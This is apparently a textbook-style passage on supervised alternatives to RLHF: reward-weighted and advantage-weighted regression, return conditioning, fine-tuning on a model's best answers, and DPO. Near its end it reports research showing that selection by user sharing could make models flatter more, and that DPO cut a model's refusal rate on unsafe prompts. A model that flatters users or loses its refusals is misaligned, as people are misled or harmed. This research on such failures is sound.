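Adding a constant to every reward changes reward-weighted regression, although it does not change the expected policy gradient. If adding 1 made the three rewards 1.2, 1.5 and 2, one step would raise the expected reward, measured on the original scale, only from 0.45 to 0.51. The weights would be closer to equal, so the update would be closer to imitating all samples equally. Negative rewards cannot be used as weights.

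Peters and Schaal faced this problem because their robots' costs had no upper limit. They passed the costs through an exponential function to make them positive, and re-estimated its steepness at every iteration. In a small example with one input and one action, this made learning four times as fast. They then trained simulated arms to move the hand along a given path with little effort, starting from random movements. A three-joint arm learned motor commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones in about two hours of simulated real time. A seven-joint arm took about six hours and followed the path almost as well, but its commands were further from the optimum.

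Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample to the assumption that an order-preserving transformation of rewards also preserves the best policy. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.67. If the weight is 3 to the power of the reward, the safe action always has weight 3, while the risky one has weight 9 a third of the time and weight 1 otherwise. Its average weight is 3.67, so training would converge on the risky action. Exponential weights preserve the best policy when each action has a fixed reward, but they favour risky actions when the reward is partly random.

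### Advantage-weighted regression

Exponential weights nevertheless became standard, because they follow from the KL-penalised objective. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, maximise improvement over the policy μ that collected the data, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from μ. The optimum has the same form as π*, with μ in place of the reference model, and fitting a network to it by forward KL gives a weighted SFT loss. Each action's weight is

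exp((R − V) / β),

where R is the return (the total reward that followed the action), V is the baseline for that state, which a value model estimates as in PPO, and β sets how strongly the weights favour high returns.

Subtracting V multiplies every weight in a given state by the same factor, so it makes no difference within that state. It matters because one network learns all states together. Suppose answers to an easy prompt earn about 0.9, answers to a hard prompt earn about 0.1, and β is 0.1. Without V, each easy answer would count about 3,000 times as much as each hard one, however good it was for its own prompt. Subtracting V makes an answer's weight depend mainly on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt.

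Peng and colleagues also reuse old data. Each iteration adds about 2,000 new samples to a store of the 50,000 most recent, then trains on all of it. They cap the weights to keep the gradients from exploding. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, reward-weighted regression reached a return of 1,400, PPO 4,920 and advantage-weighted regression 9,136. Soft Actor-Critic, which trains its policy by differentiating through a learned critic, reached 9,297. On the harder Humanoid task, advantage-weighted regression reached 4,996 and Soft Actor-Critic 8,048. Removing either the baseline V or the stored data clearly hurt performance, so the EM guarantee alone does not make reward-weighted regression work well with neural networks.

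Advantage-weighted regression has had mixed results on fixed datasets. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, it matched or beat the policies that had generated the data. On a later set of nine locomotion datasets, it averaged 34.3, while plain imitation averaged 46.4.

### Direct Advantage Regression

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, adapt the method to language models by penalising two KL divergences. One, with coefficient α, keeps the model near the fixed reference model, which limits reward over-optimisation. The other, with coefficient β, keeps it near π_t, the version that generated the current batch, which keeps each update small. The resulting weight on an answer's log-probability is

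(π_ref(y|x) / π_t(y|x))^(α/(α+β)) · exp(A / (α+β)),

where A is the answer's reward minus the average for several answers to the same prompt. The first factor reduces the weight of answers that have already become much more probable than they were under the reference model. The training loop samples answers, scores them, normalises the advantages, caps each weight and takes an SFT step. There is no value network.

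The team trained Qwen2-7B with scores from the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct, then used GPT-4-Turbo to compare its answers with the reference model's. On helpfulness prompts, the win rate was 92.7% for Direct Advantage Regression, 88.3% for RLOO (a form of REINFORCE that uses the other sampled answers as its baseline) and 72.9% for PPO. Repeated SFT on only the highest-scoring sampled answers also reached 88.3%. On summarisation, this simpler method reached 98.1%, effectively tied with Direct Advantage Regression at 98.3%, though its summaries averaged 409 characters, compared with 250 for Direct Advantage Regression. Most of the gain on summarisation therefore doesn't depend on the exact weights.

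The method's weights are all positive, so training on a bad answer still raises its probability slightly, whereas a policy gradient with a baseline would lower it. Bad answers become less common only because better ones gain more probability.

Peng and colleagues call their method a reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas He and colleagues call theirs "RL-free". The losses are nearly the same, and the "RL-free" method is more strictly on-policy because it uses fresh samples at every iteration.

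### Reward as an input

Weighting examples by reward gives poor ones little influence, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning uses them as fully as good ones. Schmidhuber proposed the method in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), and Srivastava and colleagues tested it in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The model π receives the state s and the reward r that an action a earned, and learns to predict the action. For continuous actions, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the loss as ‖a − π(s, r)‖². To use the trained model, one sets r to the maximum reward.

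In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the kind of network found in language models to choose actions based on a desired return. They wrote each recorded trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action, where the return-to-go is the sum of all rewards still to come. They trained the network with an ordinary supervised loss to predict the next action from the recent part of this sequence. At test time, the user supplies a target return and the starting state. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target and runs the network again.

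This is also a form of reweighting. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model would choose an action with probability proportional to how often it appears in the data, multiplied by how often it led to the requested return. In the three-answer example, requesting a reward of 1 would give C every time after one round of training. Requesting 0.2 would give A, because the model has learned bad answers as well as good ones.

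The 2021 experiments compared the decision transformer mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action and deliberately underestimates the value of actions that the data does not cover. All the methods learned from fixed datasets. The Atari dataset was 1% of the experience that an earlier game-playing agent had collected. A score of 100 matches a professional player on the Atari games and an expert policy on the locomotion tasks.

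| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Locomotion, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |

These results made the approach popular, although the Breakout score had a standard deviation of 97.5 across three training runs. Chen and colleagues also tested whether simply imitating the highest-return data could explain the success. On a mixed-quality HalfCheetah dataset, imitating the best 10% scored 40.8, against 36.6 for the decision transformer and 4.3 for imitating everything. They point out that finding the right percentage requires trials in the environment, but the decision transformer has a similar setting to choose, its target return. Much of the decision transformer's advantage over plain imitation seems to come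 from ignoring bad data.

### Luck, stitching and requests beyond the data

Return conditioning fails on the same gamble as exponential weighting. Only the gamble can return 2, so a model asked for a return of 2 will always gamble and will average 0.67, although the safe action would return 1. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes this problem and proposes grouping trajectories by features that the environment's randomness cannot affect, then labeling each trajectory with its group's average return. The gamble's label becomes 0.67 and the safe action's stays at 1, so a model asked for the highest label chooses the safe action. Luck matters little when a fixed reward model scores a single chatbot answer, because the same answer always gets the same score. It matters more when human ratings are inconsistent or the model acts in an unpredictable environment.

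Return conditioning is also poor at stitching, or combining the good parts of different trajectories. Suppose one trajectory earns 5 between the start and a midpoint, then nothing. Another begins elsewhere, passes through the same midpoint and earns 10 afterwards. A policy could earn 15 from the start, but the highest return recorded there is 5. If the user asks for 5, the model reaches the midpoint, the target drops to 0, and the model follows the path that earned nothing. A method that estimates values would assign 10 to the midpoint and 15 to the start. The Q-learning Decision Transformer, which Yamagata and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such estimates to correct the return labels before training. This restores stitching but requires the value learning that the decision transformer was meant to avoid.

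If the labels are not corrected, a user who asks for a return of 15 gives the network an input it has never seen from that state, and the training loss does not determine what it will do. Lee and colleagues' *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) addresses this by training the model to predict which returns are plausible from the current state, then choosing a target from the high end of that range. Zheng and colleagues' *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) collects new trajectories during training, so the range of recorded returns can grow. In the same year, Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave a theoretical guarantee for return conditioning, but it requires a nearly deterministic environment and data that covers the requested return, which are stronger assumptions than value-based methods need.

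### Conditional training of language models

The same technique works for language models, with a text marker in place of a numerical return. *Quark* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) samples text from the model, sorts it by reward into several bins, and trains the model on all of the samples, each labeled with the marker for its bin. It then samples again using the marker for the best bin, and repeats. Because that bin always contains examples, the model is never asked for a reward level missing from its training data, and the best bin can improve as sampling repeats. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original.

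Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied conditioning from the start of training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer rated each segment of the pretraining text, and segments that scored above a threshold got a "good" marker in front of them, while the rest got a "bad" marker. The model learned to predict text after both markers, and the "good" marker was used for generation. The team tested this on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows a style guide.

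The experiment also compared labelling directly with weighting, since the alternatives included reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, as well as filtering out low-scoring text. Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off between following the preferences and retaining general ability. It reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, including when the team searched for prompts that would provoke it. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. The models were small, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the scorers were classifiers and rules, not people. Labelling may have done better because low-scoring text still contains useful information about language, which filtering discards and weighting suppresses.

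## text-davinci-002 and fine-tuning on a model's best answers

The simplest way to use a reward in supervised training is to keep only the best outputs and train the model to imitate them. OpenAI trained its 2022 language model text-davinci-002 largely this way, but for months many outside researchers believed it had been trained with RLHF, and some attributed its odd behaviour to RLHF.

### The narrow outputs of text-davinci-002

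In November 2022 a researcher who writes as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse here means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs when many would be reasonable. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. The older davinci, which had only been pretrained, gave varied replies. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers.

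Raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and the text soon became nonsense at 1.9. When janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of an answer and had the model continue from there, the model sometimes repeated the original final sentence word for word.

The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. Pretraining rewards a model for being as uncertain as the text warrants, so it would not be expected to make the model so sure of 97. Reinforcement learning, however, commonly lowers a model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across possible outputs.

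On 19 November janus published a correction after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. Late that year OpenAI released a model index for researchers, which listed the method as FeedME. This was SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. According to the index, OpenAI did use RLHF with PPO on the next model in the series, text-davinci-003.

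### What OpenAI disclosed

The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) presented RLHF as the core technique behind the InstructGPT models and announced that these were now the default models for OpenAI's customers. According to a footnote, the deployed versions used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI would describe in a later publication.

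Critics on the forum LessWrong later accused OpenAI of lying, or at least of misleading people for ten months, and one asked for an example of anyone who had not made the mistake. Others replied that OpenAI had never explicitly equated text-davinci-002 with the model in the InstructGPT paper, and that individual employees had clarified the matter. The charge of lying is hard to support given the footnote. But "slightly different" was a poor description of a method that did not use PPO, and researchers could not tell from it which kind of training had produced the behaviour they were studying.

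Even after the correction, RLHF may still have contributed indirectly to the model's narrow outputs. Jan Leike, a co-author of the announcement, said that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those were RLHF models with narrow outputs, SFT may have copied the narrowness. The filter could also have caused it, if labellers gave the top score of 7 to only one style of answer. Outsiders cannot distinguish between these explanations without OpenAI's data.

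### Diversity after SFT and after RLHF

Conjecture returned to the question in March 2023 with *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF, which ordinary SFT lacks, keeps a model near its starting point. It also argues that text-davinci-003's variety counts against the theory that text-davinci-002 copied its narrowness from the model that supplied its training data, but text-davinci-003 came out later and can't have been that model.

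Commenters objected that text-davinci-003 wrote far less varied poetry. They also doubted the measurement, because next-token entropy can miss repetition across whole outputs. For example, OpenAI had once over-optimised a model for positive sentiment until every story led to a wedding party. Such a model could still have high next-token entropy.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the variety of whole outputs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The summaries varied much less after RLHF than after SFT in wording and meaning, though not in how often they contradicted one another. A larger KL penalty reduced variety further, which counts against the explanation in the Conjecture post. On general instructions, they found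 no meaningful difference between RLHF and SFT, possibly because their measures suit short outputs. The SFT summarisation model was trained on summaries by many different people, so its training data was much more varied than a set of top-rated model samples might be.

The source of the SFT data strongly affects how much diversity a model loses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. SFT on reasoning text from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. After further SFT on data from more sources, the loss was 38%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept 93% of the diversity, but it also changed the model less. On school arithmetic, the models trained this way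 got 49–61% of single attempts right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the fully trained reasoning model. Some of the diversity is lost because wrong answers disappear. On one set of coding problems, only 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used SFT, RLHF and a method that learns directly from preference pairs to train models to favour the same side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. All three methods made that side dominate the models' ordinary answers, including on topics held out of training. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. So neither SFT nor RLHF is the sole cause of narrow outputs, and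 text-davinci-002 is weak evidence about either.

### Sample, score, keep the best, repeat

FeedME belongs to a family of methods in which the developer samples answers, scores them, keeps the best, fine-tunes on those and repeats with the new model. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced an early version, expert iteration, in 2017. A tree search found better moves in a board game than the network could alone, and the network learned to imitate the search. With language models, the "expert" is often the model itself plus a filter.

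RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), introduced by Dong and colleagues in 2023, is the simplest form of fine-tuning on a model's best answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes each round as sampling several answers per prompt from the current model, keeping the highest-scoring ones and taking SFT steps on them. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner of Zelikman and colleagues (2022), generates only one answer per problem, choosing the most probable token each time, and restarts training from the original model in every round. When the answer is wrong, STaR puts the correct one in the prompt and asks the model for reasoning that leads to it. This yields training data even for problems the model never solves on its own, but the model produces that reasoning after seeing the answer.

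ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), from Google DeepMind in 2023, samples a large dataset and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the reward threshold each time, before it samples again. This reduces the amount of sampling, which is often the step that takes the most compute.

### The success-conditioned distribution

With a reward of 0 or 1, the answers that survive the filter are samples from the success-conditioned distribution. This is the model's output distribution restricted to successful answers and rescaled to sum to one:

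π₊(y|x) = π(y|x) r(x, y) / p(x),

where p(x) is the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer to the prompt is correct. In the example where A is wrong and B and C are right, the pass rate is 0.5, so the probabilities of B and C double and the distribution is 0, 0.6, 0.4. It is the target of one EM step in reward-weighted regression, and also the limit of π* as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

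Success conditioning multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the chance of success after that token to the chance before it. If 50% of continuations from some point succeed, but 80% of those that start with a particular token do, that token becomes 1.6 times as likely. Filtering keeps or discards whole answers, but with enough samples it still makes the individual steps that helped more likely.

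An exact fit would raise the pass rate to 1 in a single round on every prompt the model could solve at all, and further rounds would change nothing. In practice, the model is trained on only a few samples for some prompts and has to generalise to the rest, so training takes many rounds.

Small samples also introduce random drift. Suppose each round fits the model exactly to ten right answers drawn from the previous model. One batch might contain seven B's and three C's, and the next round would start from those proportions. The chance that two sampled right answers differ starts at 0.48 and falls by 10% per round on average, to about 0.17 after ten rounds, even though the reward favours neither answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward is enough to cause this narrowing in reinforcement learning, even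 without random drift. The policy gradient's growing preference for B over C in the three-answer example fits that argument.

### When imitating successes follows the policy gradient

The SFT gradient on the three logits is the target distribution minus the current one, or (0, 0.6, 0.4) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). It points in the same direction as the policy gradient, which was (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10), but is twice as long. The factor of two is 1 divided by the pass rate.

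Russo (2026) proves this in general in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Conditioning on success weights each sampled answer by its reward r divided by the pass rate p, so the average of ∇log π over successful answers equals E[r ∇log π]/p, which is the policy gradient divided by p. Across many prompts, p is the overall pass rate, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for dividing by it. This equivalence requires keeping every right answer. Keeping only one per prompt gives hard prompts more weight than the policy gradient would.

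The match is exact only at the model that produced the samples. Suppose training has moved the model's probabilities for A, B and C to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 but still uses the original samples. The policy gradient for this new model is (−0.09, 0.06, 0.03), which pushes B up most. The SFT gradient is (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which raises C but not B, because the fixed data contains three B's for every two C's. Russo describes these later steps as supervised steps towards a fixed target, for which the old samples are the right data. They are stale only for estimating the current model's policy gradient.

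When the samples come from a different model, as in FeedME, even the first training step differs from the policy gradient. Training for many passes over a small dataset is also a problem because the model starts to memorise particular answers. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares moderate and excessive SFT before reinforcement learning. The longer training cut token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. Accuracy on single attempts at competition mathematics rose slightly, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the gain from allowing several attempts shrank from 15.3 points to 11.2.

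Filtering also discards the failures. This doesn't change the average first gradient, which still lowers A, but it loses the negative weights that a baseline would put on wrong answers. Some later methods include failures in the likelihood loss.

### The optimisation problem behind it

Russo asks what imitating success optimises if one fits the success-conditioned distribution exactly. The answer is a trust-region problem, which means finding the largest improvement available within a set distance of the old policy. TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, works this way with a KL limit. Success conditioning uses the chi-squared divergence instead:

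χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(a) (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)²,

where π₀ is the policy that generated the data and a is an action, such as the next token. The success-conditioned policy solves

maximise L(π) subject to Σ d₊(s) χ²(π(·|s)‖π₀(·|s)) ≤ Σ d₊(s) I(s).

L(π) is the first-order estimate of the gain in success rate. It averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states the old policy visits. The weight d₊(s) is how often state s occurs in the old policy's successful attempts. The action-influence I(s) measures how much the choice of action matters in state s. It is the variance of the success probability across the old policy's actions, divided by the square of the mean success probability.

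The data determines the size of this trust region. Russo also proves that, at every state, the action-influence equals both the chi-squared distance between the old and new policies and the relative advantage of the new policy. All three quantities equal 1 in the three-answer example, where the reward's variance and squared mean are both 0.25 and the pass rate doubles from 0.5 to 1. These equalities imply that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, and that when it fails, it does so by barely changing the policy.

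In Russo's example of such a failure, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and a second succeeds 50.5% of the time. The old policy picks each half the time. The second action makes up 50.5% of the successes, so imitating them raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the second action would raise it to 50.5%. Inconsistent human ratings could create the same problem for a chatbot if a slightly better answer were only slightly more likely to get the top rating.

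Russo calls the method cautious because a fixed chi-squared limit permits much less probability on rare actions than a fixed KL limit would, but the limit here isn't fixed. If a program checks whole answers and we treat each answer as one action, the action-influence is (1 − p)/p, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, it is 99, so the target is very far from the old policy on hard prompts. The guarantee also covers only the exact target, and Russo mostly leaves the effects of finite data and imperfect fitting to further work.

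The theory also holds for graded rewards if developers scale them to between 0 and 1 and keep each answer with a probability equal to its reward. In practice, developers usually keep every answer that scores above a threshold, as OpenAI did by keeping answers rated 7. Russo simulated this with 100 options, of which 99 had volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably gave about 0.9. With fairly high thresholds, the policy found the good option faster than with the probabilistic method. Very high thresholds made the policy worse because they selected volatile options that occasionally scored near 1.

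### Rejection sampling against GRPO

Xiong and colleagues tested how useful the discarded failures are. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with 1,024 prompts per round and four answers to each, and tuned every algorithm separately. Their variant of RAFT, RAFT++, adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to correct for samples that become slightly stale within a round.

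| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

The scores are average accuracy on three mathematics tests. Plain RAFT came close to PPO on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ came within one percentage point of GRPO on both models. The clipping was necessary, because adding the ratios without it gave lower accuracy than plain RAFT.

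RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first. Its entropy then dropped quickly, its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers helps keep the model exploring. It isn't the only way to slow the drop in entropy, however. Loosening the upper clipping limit, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more, kept RAFT++'s entropy higher and improved its later results on the LLaMA model.

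They also tested variants of REINFORCE to see why GRPO beat it. REINFORCE here gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so training on a prompt with four wrong answers made all four less likely without showing the model a better one. Dropping those prompts produced most of the improvement, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added little. GRPO ignores such prompts automatically, because every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. RAFT also ignores them when it keeps only correct answers. A version of REINFORCE that dropped both all-wrong and all-right prompts scored 56.4 and 28.5, level with GRPO.

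### Repeated deployment as training

The same loop can run without any developer setting it up. People publish the model outputs they find useful, and the next model trains on web text that contains them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with Qwen3 4B on three kinds of planning puzzle, with 1,000 tasks each. A program that checks plans selected the outputs in place of users. Each generation of the model attempted every task, and the next trained on the correct attempts of all generations so far.

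After five generations, the number of tasks solved rose from 52 to 154 in Blocksworld (restacking blocks), from 41 to 206 in Rovers (planning for Mars robots) and from 33 to 97 in Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze). Later generations also found longer plans. Without the filter, the fifth generation solved only 79 Blocksworld tasks, despite training on 4,017 attempts rather than 356. The test tasks also supplied the training data, so some of the gain could come from memorization. Memorization can't explain all of it, at least in Blocksworld, where the fifth generation solved fewer than half as many tasks as it had seen solutions for.

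Corrêa and colleagues prove that SFT on valid attempts is a special case of REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward. For attempts by older models, the proof needs an effective reward proportional to

(1 − λ) + λ π_old(y|x) / π(y|x),

where λ is the share of old data. A valid old answer therefore counts for more the less likely the current model is to give it, which is no longer the plain 0/1 reward. Their experiments depart further from REINFORCE. Each generation started again from the base model and made two passes over the accumulated data, and where a task had several valid plans the team kept only the shortest. That last rule rewards brevity as well as correctness.

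In real deployment, the reward would be whatever leads people to publish some outputs and not others. Corrêa and colleagues warn that nobody specifies or inspects this reward, and that it could work against a model's safety training. For example, if users were more likely to share answers that flattered them, each generation of models would learn to flatter more, even though every developer had used only supervised training.

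## Direct Preference Optimization: preferences as classification

Filtering needs a score for each answer, but much of the feedback developers collect consists of comparisons between pairs of answers. RLHF uses these comparisons to train a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons. The method, DPO, uses the loss of an ordinary two-way classifier, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

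### Deriving the loss

The derivation combines the Bradley-Terry model with the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). RLHF starts with a reward and looks for this policy. DPO solves the same formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)):

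p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))).

The three-answer example confirms this. With β = 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1, the probability of A fell from 0.5 to 0.27 at the optimum, and that of C rose from 0.2 to 0.29. The log-ratios are −0.62 for A and 0.38 for C, which differ by 1, the true difference in reward.

The last step is to put the model being trained, π_θ, in place of π* and fit it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

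L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))].

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF with β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward and prove that it can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the optimal policy.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a judge prefers C to A and β is 0.1. Before training, the model equals the reference model, both log-ratios are 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training moves C from 0.2 to 0.4 and A from 0.5 to 0.3, the log-ratios become 0.69 and −0.51. Their difference times β, called the margin, is 0.12, and the loss falls to 0.635. But other changes lower the loss too:

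| Model | A | B | C | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C rises, A falls | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.635 |
| Both fall | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.648 |
| Both nearly vanish | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.635 |

In the third row, the probability of the preferred answer, C, has halved, but the loss has still improved because A's probability fell by four-fifths. The loss depends only on the ratio of C's probability to A's, so it doesn't depend on B, which the judge never saw.

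The gradient of the loss is

−β E[σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.47 once the margin is 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

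*Direct Preference Optimization* tests DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. In a test on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at the same KL distance, even when PPO trained on the true reward and DPO trained only on comparisons. Both methods have the same optimum, so this result is better evidence that PPO was hard to tune than that DPO has a better objective. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead.

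### Why preferred answers lose probability

If the three logits could change independently, training on this one pair would always raise C's probability, because the gradient raises C's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. But a language model computes all its logits from a shared internal state, so a change that separates C from A changes the other logits too.

A model whose internal state is a single number h is enough to show the effect. Suppose the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" are −h, 0 and h. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases h, which lowers the score of "Never", raises the score of "Yes" and leaves the score of "No" at 0. "No" therefore loses probability whenever "Yes" is already more likely than "Never".

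In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this in real models and named it likelihood displacement. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Their analysis predicts that the preferred answer loses the most probability when the two answers have similar internal representations.

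The same effect undid safety training in one of their experiments. They sampled pairs of answers to unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. DPO made both less likely, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers also prevented it but raised refusals less.

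Preferred answers often become less probable during DPO, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds this on test data as well as training data. The drop is often harmless. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio on them is then roughly −KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which becomes negative as soon as the model changes. Moving probability to unseen answers can also be an improvement. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three answers have features on a straight line, as in the "Never", "No", "Yes" case, and the best answer is missing from the data. DPO can then make the best answer more probable and both of the answers it was trained on less probable, but the loss does not distinguish this from the refusal failure.

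*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies another cause. To a first approximation, a training step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins comparisons more often than the current model predicts, and lowers it otherwise. So a good answer that wins 60% of its comparisons will lose probability if the model's implicit reward predicts 70%.

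### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

The derivation assumes that the model can represent π* exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when it can't, DPO can lower the expected reward, even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. For example, suppose three answers have true rewards 3, 2 and 1, and a model with one parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising θ makes the second-best answer more likely and the best one less likely. The model starts at θ = 0, and nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst. DPO can fit those comparisons only by raising θ. With β = 2 it settles near θ = 0.5, where the probability of the best answer has dropped from 0.33 to 0.19 and the expected reward from 2 to 1.88. Reinforcement learning with the true reward and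 the same penalty would instead lower θ and reach an expected reward of about 2.13.

The error arises because, when the model cannot fit every reward difference, DPO fits the pairs people compared most often best. RLHF can instead learn the whole reward first and then find the best policy the model can represent. Gopalan and colleagues add variables to the loss to absorb the misfit, and their version consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves a similar gap and finds that collecting fresh comparisons during training doesn't close it.

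Equivalence also requires the comparisons to cover every answer the trained model might give. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers half the time each and never gives a third. A model with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has the same DPO loss as the reference model, because the log-ratios of the first two answers fell equally, yet its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. RLHF computes the KL penalty on the model's own samples, so it would penalize the third answer. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs this full coverage and that online reinforcement learning can work with less. They also added a KL penalty, computed on the model's own unlabelled samples, to the DPO loss. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model writing Reddit summaries, this cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44% to 50.5%.

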